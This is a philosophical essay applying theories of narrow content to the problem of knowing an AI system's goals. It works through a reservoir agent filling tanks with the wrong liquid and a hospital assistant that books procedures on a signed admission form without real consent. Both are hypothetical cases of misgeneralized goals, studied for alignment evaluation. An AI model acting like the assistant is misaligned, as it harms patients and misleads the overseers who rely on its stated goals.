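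A more serious difficulty is that the table relies on Putnam's account of broad content. Putnam's speakers reserve "water" for a single kind of liquid, and nothing in the reservoir agent corresponds to that practice. One could reasonably say that its goal in all three contexts is for the tanks to be full of whatever produces the right readings, in which case the function would return the same goal for each context. Fodor's proposal can't settle whether this is right, because it takes its outputs from a separate theory of broad content.

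### Moving an agent after training

Suppose that Putnam's account does apply, and that the town trains the agent on H2O and then moves it to a site where the pipes carry XYZ. The agent's goal will still be about H2O at first, because the history that determines what the goal is about is the same as it was before the move. Oscar goes on thinking about H2O for the same reason after a spaceship drops him on Twin Earth. The agent will fill the new tanks with XYZ, which on this account will be a mistake.

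The content may change over time. In 1988 Burge introduced what philosophers call slow switching, in which someone like Oscar stays on Twin Earth for years. As he interacts more with XYZ and less with H2O, his thoughts seem to gradually come to be about XYZ, although he notices no difference.

A machine that continues to learn after deployment can undergo the same change, since its readings would come increasingly from XYZ. The case of an agent with frozen weights is less clear. It learns nothing from the new liquid but operates with it for years, and whether use alone can change what a state refers to depends again on the theory of broad content. An engineer could not discover the switch in either case by comparing the agent with a copy that had stayed at the first site, because identical readings would have kept the two files identical.

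### Putting the content into words

Fodor suspected that his proposal bothers people mainly because nobody can say what a narrow content is. English words have broad content, so when an engineer on Earth says the agent's goal is for the tanks to be full of water, she is talking about H2O. She has given the function's value for one context, not the function itself. Fodor replied that although we can't express the shared content, we can "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence, as in "whatever 'Water is wet' expresses for both Oscars".

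Valerie Walker and Stich independently proposed a notation that makes this more systematic. For a sentence p, [p] stands for the content shared by all states whose broad content is p and their counterparts in exact duplicates. Stich adapts Putnam's example to a single country where pots are made of aluminum in the south and molybdenum in the north. Two duplicates, both named Sam and one from each region, say "Pots are typically made of aluminum." Each man's belief has both the content [pots are typically made of aluminum] and the content [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Likewise, the reservoir agent's goal has both the content [the tanks are full of H2O] and the content [the tanks are full of XYZ].

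The brackets solve the problem of expression, but they produce the coarse classes that Stich complains about. Stich and Keller could both have beliefs with the content [there is a fat cat in the room], but only Stich could form the belief by seeing the cat.

A second reservoir agent could use a spectrometer to identify H2O and close the valves when XYZ arrives. If both agents have the goal of filling the tanks with H2O, both have the bracketed content [the tanks are full of H2O]. But only the agent without the spectrometer would fill the town's tanks with XYZ.

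Kenneth Taylor pointed out that Fodor's function does not cause this problem. The brackets require, roughly, that a state's function return p in *some* context, while Fodor requires two functions to agree in *every* context. If an exact duplicate of the agent with the spectrometer somehow came to exist in a world of XYZ, it would presumably still be looking for H2O, whereas the simpler agent's duplicate there would be looking for XYZ. Fodor's proposal therefore correctly assigns the two agents different narrow contents.

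Stich answers that this standard may be much too strict. If Keller's belief differs from his in narrow content, the beliefs of people who differ from him less probably do too, until only exact duplicates share narrow content. I think both men are right. The brackets are too loose to predict behavior, and requiring agreement in every context is so strict that a reservoir agent might fail the requirement after a minor retraining.

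The inexpressibility itself seems a fairly minor problem. Aydede observes that if a narrow content is a set of pairs, we can in principle express it. The table above does this in ordinary English for three pairs. A complete list would be endless, but an engineer could settle for listing the pairs for the contexts she cares about.

### Finding the function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Fodor describes what sort of thing a narrow content is without telling us how to find the narrow content of a particular state. Apparently any function from contexts to contents would qualify, including one that returned H2O on Earth and dogs on Twin Earth. The encyclopedia suggests that we are interested only in functions that a mind could somehow implement, and that our real interest may then be in the algorithm that computes the function.

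In a 1991 reply to Ned Block, Fodor described something like a procedure for finding a concept's narrow content. He imagined taking his "dog" concept to Twin Earth, along with the mechanisms that make it respond to dogs. There it would respond to twin-dogs, the local animals that look like dogs. Repeating this in other worlds gives one property for each world, and the set of these world-property pairs is the concept's narrow content.

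Engineers can carry out part of this procedure with a neural network by installing copies of the reservoir agent at sites with different liquids and recording which liquids it accepts. But this varies only the context of occurrence. To vary the context of acquisition, they would have to train the agent again on XYZ, and because the readings match, they would get the same weights and the same valve commands. No measurement of the agent could reveal that its goal was now XYZ. They could determine that only with a theory of broad content, which they would need before they could fill in the function.

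Anyone applying Fodor's proposal to an AI system would also have to decide which part of the system to hold fixed across contexts. Block and Stalnaker raised this problem for a later theory that builds on Fodor's. If a sentence-like state in someone's brain is identified only by its form, a state with the same form in another possible brain might mean something different, such as that dogs have fur. Similarly, a channel that tracks cheese in one maze-solving network might track walls in another. Holding the entire network fixed avoids this problem, but then the function applies only to exact copies of that network.

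Manfredi (1993) raises a more basic objection. Fodor wanted classification by narrow content to match classification by causal powers, and he wanted narrow content to determine broad content once a state was anchored. Manfredi examines the two most plausible readings of Fodor's proposal and concludes that neither meets both requirements.

### Why Fodor gave up the need for narrow content

In *The Elm and the Expert*, published in the mid-1990s, Fodor decided that psychology could do without narrow content. On his new theory, content is broad because it consists of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and things in the world. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, reconstruct the problem this created. If the mind is a computer, its internal states have to carry out psychological laws about content, but no internal state can guarantee a relation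 to something outside. Fodor compared such a guarantee to having ears guaranteeing that one has siblings.

Fodor's solution was to require only that computational states and contents go together reliably, in our world and in worlds with similar laws, even if this isn't guaranteed. In the same way, things that look like dollar bills nearly always are dollar bills, because the police suppress counterfeiting, and that is good enough for shopkeepers. Psychological laws hold other things being equal, so a few exceptions are acceptable as long as they are unsystematic.

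Fodor then argued that the troublesome cases are exceptions of this kind. XYZ is chemically impossible, so Putnam's example never arises. Other twin cases, such as jade, do occur, but Fodor regarded them as accidents. He said the same of cases where one content corresponds to two computational states. Oedipus, for example, wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although they were the same woman. If people were regularly this ignorant of whom they were thinking about, practical reasoning would be useless.

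Brook and Stainton find it curious that Fodor promised mechanisms comparable to the police but, in these two kinds of case, mostly argued that none was needed. They also think he underrated the appeal of narrow content. Our thoughts seem to keep their contents wherever we go, and we seem to know what those contents are.

I find Fodor's answer more persuasive for psychology than for the evaluation of AI systems. Psychologists looking for general laws can ignore rare accidents, but a single tank of the wrong liquid might do great harm to a town that relies on an automated system for its drinking water. Engineers also readily put AI systems into unfamiliar settings, while people are far less likely to face a change like moving to another planet.

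### Aydede's argument that narrow content survived

Aydede argues that Fodor's new theory brings narrow content back under another name. According to that theory, a symbol in the brain means *water* if water would cause the symbol to occur, as a matter of law, and if anything else that would cause it does so only because water does. Vodka in a clear glass may make someone think of water, for example, but it wouldn't if water didn't. Water can meet these conditions even if it has never actually caused the symbol. Fodor wanted this result because it explains how people can think about unicorns.

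But Oscar and Twin Oscar are physically identical, so the same things would cause their symbols to occur. If XYZ were possible, those things would include both H2O and XYZ, so the theory seems to give both men the same disjunctive content, *H2O or XYZ*.

Fodor tried two ways of avoiding this. One was to suggest that XYZ doesn't count for Oscar if he really couldn't reach any, as opposed to merely never having come across it. Aydede replies by imagining two tribes in different parts of a forest, one with H2O and the other with XYZ. The only route between them is a mountain pass that a taboo forbids anyone to cross, or that nobody will have the means to cross for twenty generations. Aydede doubts that there is a non-arbitrary rule for deciding whether people in such cases could "really" reach the other liquid.

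Fodor's other suggestion was that people have a settled policy of using "water" for one kind of thing, so they would stop applying it to XYZ if they could tell the difference. Aydede objects that a theory meant to explain content can't assume policies, which already have content. He adds that someone who learns to tell the liquids apart has acquired new dispositions, so their later usage doesn't show what the symbol meant before.

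If Aydede is right, the function from contexts to contents still exists but is now constant, returning *H2O or XYZ* (along with anything else the men couldn't distinguish from water) in every context. He calls this more or less "extensionally equivalent" to Fodor's earlier narrow content. That seems slightly too strong, because the disjunction no longer shows which liquid goes with which history. But the disjunction fits the reservoir agent, which has no policy about kinds of liquid for Fodor to appeal to.

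Aydede thinks that answers other than the disjunctive one can also be correct. He discusses marine bacteria whose internal magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this leads them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would lead them up into it. The magnets would track magnetic north anywhere, but in northern seas they also reliably indicate oxygen-free water. Aydede suggests that the first kind of description is more useful for explaining and predicting behavior, and the second for understanding how an organism gets along in its actual surroundings. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's habit of running right was a good guide to coins in levels like those it was trained on.

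### What the function would tell an evaluator

Even if an evaluator had the complete function for the reservoir agent, she would still need to know the agent's context to find out its actual goal. She can usually investigate the training history, because training is over and the engineers may have kept records. She can't know every site where someone will later install the agent, but if training anchors the goal, those sites mostly won't change which liquid the goal is about.

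If the evaluator learns that the training pipes held H2O, Fodor's function assigns the agent the goal of filling the tanks with H2O, which is what the town wants. This doesn't protect the town if the supply later switches to XYZ, because the agent will fill the tanks anyway. The evaluator would learn more by ignoring which context goes with which liquid and listing all the liquids that the function returns. That list, which is close to Aydede's disjunction, would show her which substances the agent can't distinguish from water. However, the practical way to compile it is to test the sensors with different liquids, and after that she no longer needs the function.

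A more modest version of the theory might be somewhat useful to the evaluator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating narrowness as relative to a set of possibilities, so that a content is narrow if duplicates share it throughout that set. Let S be the set of contexts in which the training and deployment sites both have ordinary mains water. She could then claim that n(c) = *the tanks are full of H2O* for every c in S. Within S, the liquid the agent aims at is the same as the liquid it will accept. Her claim wouldn't cover a site outside S, and to know whether a site belongs in S, she would have to examine its water supply rather than the network.

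## Loar's distinction between psychological and social content

Brian Loar began with the sentences people use to report thoughts, whereas Fodor began with a thought's broad content and asked how it would vary from one context to another. In *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988), Loar argued that a belief has more than one content. In a report such as "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his ankles", he argued, the words after "that" usually give only one of these contents, and not the one that explains what Bert does.

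Loar called the content of an ordinary "that" clause social content, because it depends on how a linguistic community uses the words. Psychological content is whatever distinguishes one belief or desire from another in commonsense explanations of thought and action. Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, takes Loar to mean that these explanations are from the person's own point of view. Loar thought we understand other people by projecting our understanding of ourselves onto them.

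He found two assumptions in Burge's argument about arthritis:

- (A) If two belief reports use the same word in the "that" clause, and everything else is equal, the beliefs have the same psychological content.
- (B) If the reports differ, the beliefs differ in psychological content.

### Pierre and Paul

Loar's case against (A) starts from a puzzle Saul Kripke published in 1979. Pierre lives in France, where he hears about a city called "Londres" and comes to believe, in French, that it is pretty. Later he visits London without realizing it is the same place, sees only a squalid part, and decides, in English, that London is not pretty. If we translate his French in the usual way, we have to say that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it isn't, although he has made no mistake in logic.

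Loar changed the ending so that Pierre sees an attractive part of the city and decides that London is pretty. Now a single report, "Pierre believes that London is pretty", covers both of his beliefs. They are still two beliefs, because they connect differently with the rest of what he thinks. Davies suggests that Pierre might think that Buckingham Palace is in Londres but not in London. If he wanted to see the palace, he would leave London to look for it.

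The same thing can happen with general terms. Loar's Paul speaks English but learned about one kind of animal under its French name, "chat". He also learns about animals called "cats" and doesn't realize that they are the same kind. He believes that all chats have tails and that all cats have tails, and we would report both beliefs by saying that he believes all cats have tails. Yet Paul could think that cats chase mice and chats don't.

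In another version, Paul thinks he has "arthrite" in his thigh and ankles, and "arthritis" in his ankles. In English, we would report both of his beliefs about his ankles in the same words. A doctor could persuade him that he has no "arthritis" there without changing his belief about "arthrite". Loar concluded that Bert and his doctor may also have beliefs with different psychological contents when each believes that Bert has arthritis in his ankles. Segal traces this use of "arthrite" to a paper Loar published in 1987, and compares it with another of Kripke's cases, in which a man doesn't realize that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are the same person.

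Derk Pereboom objected to drawing conclusions about two people's beliefs from a case where one person has two beliefs. Suppose Alfred in England and his counterpart in France think exactly the same things about arthritis, each in his own language. Alfred could still go to France, hear about "arthrite", believe for a while that he has two diseases, and be surprised to learn that they are one. If his surprise shows that the concepts differ, then Alfred and his counterpart never shared a concept, even though they reason and act as similarly as speakers of two languages can.

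Davies accepts this result, on the grounds that each man would respond differently to the other's word. But on those grounds, even an English and a French doctor couldn't share a concept, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare an AI system's concepts with a person's. Davies's better reply is that Loar doesn't need the test. Given syringes of cortisone, the doctor would inject only Bert's ankles, while Bert would inject his ankles and his thigh. This difference is enough reason to think that they conceive of the disease differently.

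### One conception in two communities

Loar argued against (B) using Burge's own second situation, in which Bert's community applies "arthritis" more widely. He accepted that, in that situation, it would be false to say that Bert believes he has arthritis. But Bert thinks about his illness in the same way in both communities. Davies points out that if someone gave Bert an ointment for "arthritis", he would rub it on his thigh in either one. Loar concluded that Burge had made an important discovery about reports of belief, but not about what explains behavior.

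In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt thinks Loar conceded too much. He imagines Marge, who announces that a diamond's quality depends on the number of its "faucets". We would naturally report this as her belief, but on reflection nobody supposes she was thinking about plumbing. She meant facets. Natural belief reports can therefore be false, and Pitt thinks Burge's report about arthritis may be false too. If so, beliefs don't need a second, social content.

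Marge, however, would presumably respond to correction differently from Bert. When the doctor corrects him, Bert keeps the word "arthritis" and gives up his belief about his thigh. If someone explained to Marge what a faucet is, she would presumably give up the word and keep her belief about diamonds. Burge can say that Bert was relying on other people to settle what he was thinking about, and that Marge wasn't.

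Pitt also objects that Loar's two contents can contradict each other. In his version of the example, Paul believes that some of the cats in the neighborhood are really giant salamanders. Paul sees one of these cats in the next yard and mutters "There's that cat again", and his aunt reports that he believes a cat is there. If her report is true, one belief represents the animal both as a mammal and as an amphibian. This would be absurd if both contents described how Paul thinks of the animal, but Loar used only psychological content for that, and the aunt's report is for a listener who wants to know what is in the yard.

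### Realization conditions

Loar used two diaries to explain what psychological content represents if it isn't what a "that" clause expresses. In the first, Bert writes that his ankles hurt, that he must have arthritis, and that he is going to the doctor. A reader who doesn't know which community Bert lives in can't tell exactly what he means by "arthritis", but does know how the world would be if Bert's conception of it were correct. Loar called the set of possible worlds that fit this conception the "realization conditions" of Bert's beliefs.

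The entry in the second diary reads "Hot and sunny today; phoned Maria to invite her to the beach", but someone has torn off the date. The reader doesn't know which day must have been sunny for the entry to be true, yet still understands why the writer phoned Maria. Loar's final proposal combines the two ideas in realization conditions, which describe the world as the thinker conceives it and leave open who, where and when the thinker is.

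Balog, in *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, explains how Loar's conditions differ from a function like Fodor's. In Bert's actual community, Fodor's function returns arthritis, a disease of the joints, because that is what Bert's word refers to. Loar's conditions instead return what Bert takes arthritis to be, a disease of joints and muscles, and so preserve the misconception that explains why he puts ointment on his thigh.

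Loar had considered the function and rejected it. He thought it couldn't distinguish believing that gin is delicious from believing that vodka is, since each belief concerns whatever liquid lies at the start of a certain kind of causal path. Balog finds it unclear why Loar assumed this. A function that took account of what drinkers know about the taste of gin would presumably not return vodka.

Loar also believed that no "that" clause could express psychological content. Pitt finds this implausible because, if Bert's conception consists of propositions he entertains, some clause ought to express them, even if ordinary reports are less exact. McKinsey similarly holds that some belief reports have narrow content, namely those whose words all have narrow meanings, which leaves open how many such words there are.

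### Stalnaker's reply

Robert Stalnaker argued in 1990 that Loar's realization conditions derive from broad content. To work out which worlds fit Bert's belief, we have to know what the belief would be about in each world, which depends on facts outside Bert.

This argument reflects a different view of what it is to take the world to be a certain way. According to Schwarz, Stalnaker defines contents in terms of actual objects in the subject's environment, whereas David Lewis's contents are purely descriptive. On Stalnaker's view, Bert's understanding of his illness already includes a particular doctor, a particular disease and a word that belongs to his community. Stalnaker wrote that we can avoid external content only "by moving the external world itself into the mind".

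Davies answers that the community may have caused Bert's conception without being part of it. Other people taught him the word, but the result is an internal state that any duplicate of him would share. This is true, but Stalnaker can agree that the state is inside Bert and still deny that it represents anything in particular independently of its surroundings.

A more promising answer is to redescribe Bert's conception without mentioning any particular thing around him. Davies suggests that Bert believes, roughly, that he has the rheumatoid disease that the people around him call "arthritis". A duplicate in the other community could believe exactly the same thing. But the description still contains "rheumatoid" and "disease", and Burge could build a similar case for either word. Those words would have to be replaced too, and Loar came to doubt that anyone could ever replace them all. According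 to Balog, Loar thought that even spatial concepts and the concept of a physical object depend partly on something like pointing, so their reference is fixed from outside.

Stalnaker also complains that Loar gives no basis for saying whether narrow content has changed. Davies replies that exact duplicates will share it, which Stalnaker accepts. But the hospital needs to know whether its assistant has the same goal after retraining as before, and the two versions are not duplicates.

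### What thinkers can tell about their own thoughts

Another of Loar's reasons for believing in psychological content came from introspection. Pierre can tell, just by thinking about it, that his beliefs about Londres and London are distinct. Loar called the principle behind this the transparency of content, which Balog states as "whatever appears, from an unconfused perspective, as content, is content." Loar also observed that people can seem to themselves to be thinking about an object that doesn't exist. From the inside, this is no different from thinking about a real one, which suggested to him that the content they notice doesn't depend on the object.

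Burge's account of self-knowledge offers an alternative explanation. Suppose Oscar thinks, "I am thinking that water is wet." That thought contains the thought that water is wet, so whatever settles the content of one settles the content of the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that Oscar must be in the right kind of environment to have the thought, but doesn't need to know that he is. His knowledge of his own mind could therefore be knowledge of broad content. Balog similarly objects to Loar that even if we grasp the meaning of our thoughts directly, it doesn't follow that what we grasp is narrow.

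Paul Boghossian replies that after a slow switch to Twin Earth, Oscar can't discover by reflection that his thoughts now concern XYZ. Burge accepts that Oscar couldn't compare his thoughts from before and after the switch and notice the difference. A defender of Loar can say that Oscar must then be learning by reflection only what those thoughts have in common. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens respond that knowing what one is thinking doesn't require being able to distinguish it from every alternative. In the same way, I can recognize a friend at the door even if I couldn't tell her from an identical twin.

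That seems right, and it weakens Loar's appeal to reflection. Pierre's case shows that people can notice differences that ordinary reports leave out, but not that what they notice is independent of their surroundings.

Burge's point also limits what an evaluator can learn by questioning an AI system. Suppose she asks the hospital assistant what its goal is, and it answers that it acts only with the patient's consent. If the answer draws on the goal state itself, "consent" may have the same content in the answer as in the goal. The answer would then be correct, but it wouldn't reveal that the assistant treats an admission form as sufficient consent. If the assistant is instead repeating the kind of thing found in its training text, the answer might be unrelated to what steers its bookings.

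### Consent in the social sense

An administrator's report that the assistant's goal is to obtain consent before acting may well be true. The assistant learned the word "consent" from the writing of people who use it correctly, it uses the word in the hospital's records, and in most cases it does what a careful nurse would do. If Burge is right about Bert, the report can be true even if the assistant doesn't fully understand consent.

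But suppose a patient signs the admission form on Monday, and on Wednesday a surgeon adds a procedure that nobody has discussed with her. A nurse would ask the patient, but the assistant finds the form and books the procedure. In Loar's terms, the administrator has correctly reported the social content of the assistant's goal, while its psychological content, if it has any, is closer to "act only with a signature on file". So a claim in ordinary words that a system is aligned can be true even if the system would alarm anyone who knew which concept was guiding it.

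The assistant could be in Pierre's position. Suppose it works in English and French, and has learned to accept an admission form when the records say "consent" but to ask about each procedure when they say "consentement". Someone describing its goals in English would attribute a single goal to it, but it would treat English-speaking and French-speaking patients differently. An evaluator who tested it only in French would see nothing wrong.

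### Whether a language model defers

Bert defers to his doctor and treats the correction as information about the disease he had in mind all along. If the hospital tells its assistant that admission forms don't cover later procedures, the assistant might treat the correction the same way. Its goal would stay the same, and the assistant would have learned that it had been failing to achieve that goal. Or the correction might give the assistant a new goal, in which case it had been achieving the old one.

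This question arises mainly for corrections the assistant receives as text. When engineers retrain it, they change the weights directly, and the assistant has no chance to interpret the change.

An apology is poor evidence of deference, because a language model can learn to apologize from the many apologies in its training text. Canceling bookings that rest on an admission form is better evidence, but still ambiguous, since a system with a new goal would also have a reason to cancel them. The assistant's behavior before anyone corrects it would be more revealing. Suppose it can look up the hospital's consent policy, but doing so delays the booking. It has a reason to check doubtful cases if its goal is to have whatever the hospital's experts count as consent, but not if its goal is to have a signature on file.

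It would also help to vary who makes the correction. A person who defers to others about consent accepts correction from the legal department but not from a note a visitor slipped into the file. A system that accepts both is suggestible rather than deferential.

Obedience is harder to rule out. The evaluator could compare the system's responses to two messages from the legal department. One explains that an admission form is not consent to later procedures, and the other tells staff not to rely on the forms this week because of an audit. An obedient system would stop using the forms in both cases. A deferring system should also change what it counts as consent elsewhere, such as in a story about another hospital, but only after the first message.

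Finally, the evaluator could look for Marge's pattern, in which the assistant keeps its concept but changes the word for it. The assistant would fit this pattern if it responded to the correction by relabeling its forms "authorizations" and otherwise behaved as before.

Brown and Young's maze agents, which kept some values from one stage of training through the next, are only indirectly relevant here. An agent that treated the second stage as further information about the same goal would have had no reason to keep a preference that the new evidence contradicted. But these agents had no language, no experts to consult, and no indication that the second goal was meant to correct the first. The result suggests what training without deference looks like, but it doesn't show how a language model responds to a correction it can read.

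Whether a system defers to experts is an internal matter, because an exact duplicate would respond to the same corrections in the same way. A theory of narrow content can therefore include deference in the content, as Davies's description of Bert's belief does. The assistant's narrow goal might be to act only with what the experts around it call "consent". Two copies in communities with different standards would share that goal but book different procedures once they had learned the local rules. An evaluator would have to find out what the local experts think to predict what such an assistant will do. If the assistant doesn't defer, the experts' opinions affect only whether the administrator's report is true.

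### Loar's later appeal to experience

In 1988 Loar explained psychological content in terms of conceptual role and, less definitely, perception. He later decided that conceptual role was not enough. Roles consist of dispositions to move from one thought to another, and in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* (2003) he called them "too blank" to be the content we are aware of when we think.

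His new account begins with conscious perception. If a brain in a vat received exactly the signals your brain receives, its experience would be just like yours when you look at a lemon, even though it had never been near one. Loar thought that both experiences seem to be *of* something, whether or not anything is there, and that we can't separate this apparent directedness from how the experience feels. He described the inner side of perception as "paint that points". On his view, the directedness belongs to the experience, so you and the brain share it.

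Other concepts get their content from perception in stages. The concept *that lemon* gets its directedness from the experience of seeing the lemon. The concept *lemon* depends on past experiences and a disposition to recognize further lemons. More theoretical concepts, such as *mother*, get their content from their connections with perceptual ones. Phenomenal intentionality is the general view that content of this kind comes from conscious experience. Pitt, who accepts a version of this view, recalls hearing Fodor call the idea of an essential link between content and consciousness "intellectual suicide".

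Pitt objects that Loar recognized only sensory experience. He doubts that anyone could build the concepts of logical necessity or a transfinite number out of how things look, sound or feel, even with inferential connections. Consent seems to raise a similar difficulty, since a freely given signature may look exactly like a coerced one. Pitt also denies that a concept can contain a perception, any more than a sound can contain a smell. After many conversations with someone born without a sense of smell, he decided that her concept of smelling was no different from his.

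He finds a tension in Loar's account as well. Loar held that conceptual roles help distinguish one thought from another, but also that content comes from the intrinsic character of experience. Connecting an experience to other states usually doesn't change what the experience is like, so it is hard to see how the connections could add content.

Pitt himself proposes that thinking has a distinctive kind of experience, which differs from thought to thought. He argues that we can tell without inference whether we are thinking about chemistry or about beer, and that we couldn't do this unless the two thoughts differed in consciousness. This avoids having to derive the concept of consent from the senses. It also makes the content of thought depend even more directly on consciousness, and it relies on introspective claims that many philosophers reject.

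If the hospital assistant has no experience, then on either view none of its states has this kind of narrow content. The role of its goal state still explains why it books a procedure when it finds a form. But consent doesn't seem any particular way to the assistant, so the goal state has no psychological content in Loar's sense. The administrator's report might still be useful, but Loar's examples don't show whether it could be literally true, because everyone in them has both kinds of content.

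A system that did have experience would raise a different problem for anyone trying to discover its goals by inspection. Loar believed that experience and narrow content are physical, but Balog explains that he also thought we can grasp narrow content only from the subject's perspective. An engineer could therefore know every weight in the network, including those that realize the goal, and still not know the goal's content. Loar's remedy with other people is to imagine being in their position, which works because people are so alike. An engineer who tried this with the assistant would probably imagine what *she* means by "consent" and miss the admission forms.

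## Whether narrow content can say when a goal is achieved

Suppose the tanks at both reservoir sites are full of XYZ and every reading is normal. The agent trained on XYZ has achieved its goal, but if Putnam's account applies, the agent trained on H2O has not. Since the two agents are duplicates, their goals have the same narrow content, so that content alone can't determine which agent has succeeded.

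Fodor noticed that narrow content alone doesn't determine whether a thought is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, both Oscars think "Lake Superior is full of water" when the lake is full of XYZ. Twin Oscar is right and Oscar is wrong, though their thoughts have the same narrow content. If narrow content is a function from contexts to broad contents, it divides outcomes into successes and failures only once a context is given. Some philosophers doubt that anything without truth conditions should be called "content". This doubt is especially serious for goals, because a state that aims at no particular outcome is hardly a goal.

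### The diagonal proposition

One repair uses an idea that Robert Stalnaker introduced for a different purpose. Stalnaker suggested it as a way to understand Loar's realization conditions, but it isn't clear that anyone has proposed it as a theory of narrow content.

The idea requires centered worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a centered world is a possible world with an individual and a time marked, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. It includes the individual's whole history and surroundings, so it can serve as a context for Fodor's function. Without the marked individual and time, it is also a possible world in which a goal is either achieved or not.

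The table shows four contexts for the reservoir agent's goal that the tank is full of water. Each row gives the goal's broad content in one context, and the columns show whether the world of each context satisfies that content.

| Context | World 1 (XYZ in tank) | World 2 (H2O in tank) | World 3 (XYZ in tank) | World 4 (sulfuric acid in tank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Trained on XYZ, tank holds XYZ | **True** | False | True | False |
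| 2. Trained on H2O, tank holds H2O | False | **True** | False | False |
| 3. Trained on H2O, tank holds XYZ | False | True | **False** | False |
| 4. Trained on H2O, tank holds sulfuric acid | False | True | False | **False** |

The diagonal proposition consists of the values in bold, which evaluate each context's goal in that context's own world. If n is Fodor's function and w(c) is the world of context c, then

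d(c) = the truth value of n(c) in w(c).

The diagonal is true when the tank is full of whichever liquid the agent's representation of water is anchored in. The tank holds the same liquid in contexts 1 and 3, but the diagonal has different values there because the agents were trained on different liquids. Duplicates share the whole diagonal because they share the function that generates it.

The diagonal also seems to describe Oscar's state of mind better than any row does. In 1750 he can't tell which row he is in, but he can work out that if his word "water" is anchored in XYZ and the beaker in front of him holds XYZ, then his belief that it holds water is true.

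Two duplicates in one world can still differ in whether they achieve their goals, because each is at the center of a different centered world. For example, two people who want to be warm want the same thing in one sense, but one of them can be warm while the other is freezing.

### What to hold constant

Whoever fills in the table must decide which contexts to include. Each must contain the goal state, which again raises the question of what to hold fixed across contexts. In 1999 Ned Block and Stalnaker argued that the likely answers all fail.

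If only the state's form has to match, the diagonal is true in too many worlds. It would be true in a world with furry dogs and no watery liquid if, in that world, Oscar's mental sentence for "Water is wet" meant that dogs have fur. If the broad content has to match, the diagonal is true in too few worlds, because it won't be true in Twin Oscar's. Requiring the same narrow content gives the right result, but only someone who already knows the narrow content can apply that requirement.

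Holding every weight in a network constant isn't quite enough to preserve what its states represent. If someone connects the reservoir agent's density input to a feed of share prices, the state that used to represent a full tank may represent something about the stock market or nothing at all. The engineers would have to hold the sensors and valves constant too.

They would also need to specify the program that runs the weights. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers discusses a biological version of this problem, which he credits to Justin Fisher. Fisher imagines "pulselings", creatures whose brains work properly only because cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second. For a moment, a pulseling's brain could be physically identical to the brain of a creature that evolved without the rays, even though one is driving a car and the other is playing the saxophone.

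Chalmers accepts that exact physical duplicates may therefore differ mentally. He prefers to compare twins that share a functional organization and conscious experiences. A functional organization consists of a system's parts, the states they can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs. Comparing functional organization suits AI systems well, because two machines with different chips could have the same organization, and one file of weights could have different organizations when run by two different programs.

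### Applying the diagonal to goals

Chalmers also objects that a diagonal proposition has a truth value only in centered worlds where the state exists at the center, so in effect every state represents itself as existing. But his thought that he is a philosopher should be true of a philosopher who isn't thinking that thought. Similarly, the thought that someone is thinking should be false in a world without thinkers, rather than having no truth value.

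Chalmers, Block and Stalnaker were discussing beliefs. Applying the diagonal to goals has two further consequences.

Suppose the reservoir agent opens the last valve at noon, the town erases the agent at one, and the tank fills at two. At two there is no goal state at the center, so the full tank counts as neither a success nor a failure on the diagonal. This seems wrong, because people who write wills have goals for the time after their death, and the town would naturally say that the agent's goal had been achieved. The same gap arises for outcomes that matter for AI safety, such as those in which someone has shut a system down or given it another goal.

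The second consequence is that a change in either the liquid in the tank or the liquid the goal is anchored in could make the diagonal true, since it is true if the two match. Suppose the pipes switch to XYZ for years, and the agent goes on learning until its goal concerns XYZ. The XYZ in the tank was the wrong liquid at first and is now the right one. An agent that aimed at the diagonal would have no reason to prefer replacing the liquid to waiting for its own goal to change. People who want water do not aim at the diagonal, since someone dying of thirst would not be satisfied by a treatment that made the word "water" refer to sand.

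Both consequences arise from placing the center at the time of the outcome. An evaluator can avoid them by placing it earlier, when the agent has the goal, and treating the goal as being about the future, such as the tank being full at two o'clock. The goal state then exists at the center, and later changes in the anchor don't affect the evaluation.

But the result now depends on which time the evaluator chooses. The tanks of XYZ are a failure by the goal the agent had before the pipes switched, but a success by the goal it has years later. Nothing inside the agent determines which goal she should use. The diagonal also still has no value in worlds where the agent never had the goal, so she can't use it to judge whether things would have turned out as the agent wants if nobody had built the agent.

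### Scenarios considered as actual

Chalmers's own account of narrow content doesn't require the state to exist at the center. On this account, something is epistemically possible if a thinker can't rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. A scenario is an epistemic possibility with every detail filled in, and the narrow content of a thought is the set of scenarios that the thought endorses. Scenarios closely resemble centered worlds, and Chalmers treats them as the same for some purposes.

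A thought endorses a scenario if anyone who accepts that the scenario is actual should also accept the thought. Suppose Oscar learns that the lakes around him have always been full of XYZ. He will conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. So his thought that the lakes contain water endorses both the H2O scenario and the XYZ scenario, while his thought that water is H2O endorses only the first.

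Chalmers calls this considering a scenario as actual. We consider a scenario as counterfactual when we take for granted that the lakes really contain H2O and ask whether they would have contained water if XYZ had filled them instead. Putnam answers no, but on Chalmers's account that answer has no bearing on narrow content.

The description of a scenario can't include the word "water", because it applies to different liquids on the two planets. Chalmers allows only semantically neutral terms, which are roughly those not vulnerable to Twin Earth cases, plus "I" and "now" to mark the center. If D is a complete neutral description of a scenario and S is a sentence that expresses the thought, the thought endorses the scenario when "if D, then S" is a priori.

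The restriction excludes most names, words for natural kinds, and any word the speaker uses with deference to others. Chalmers thinks that "friend", "action", "cause" and "two" are probably neutral, at least in their core uses. Schroeter, Soames and Sawyer have each questioned whether a suitable neutral language is possible. "Consent" seems more like "friend" than like "water", but only for a speaker who doesn't defer about it. If the hospital assistant does defer, a neutral description would have to mention what the experts around it count as consent.

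This account has a clear advantage over the diagonal and Fodor's function because it doesn't need a separate theory of broad content to supply the results. It can also count a tank as full of water after the town has erased the agent. However, an evaluator who considers the tanks of XYZ as actual still has to choose a time for the center, either before the pipes switched or years later.

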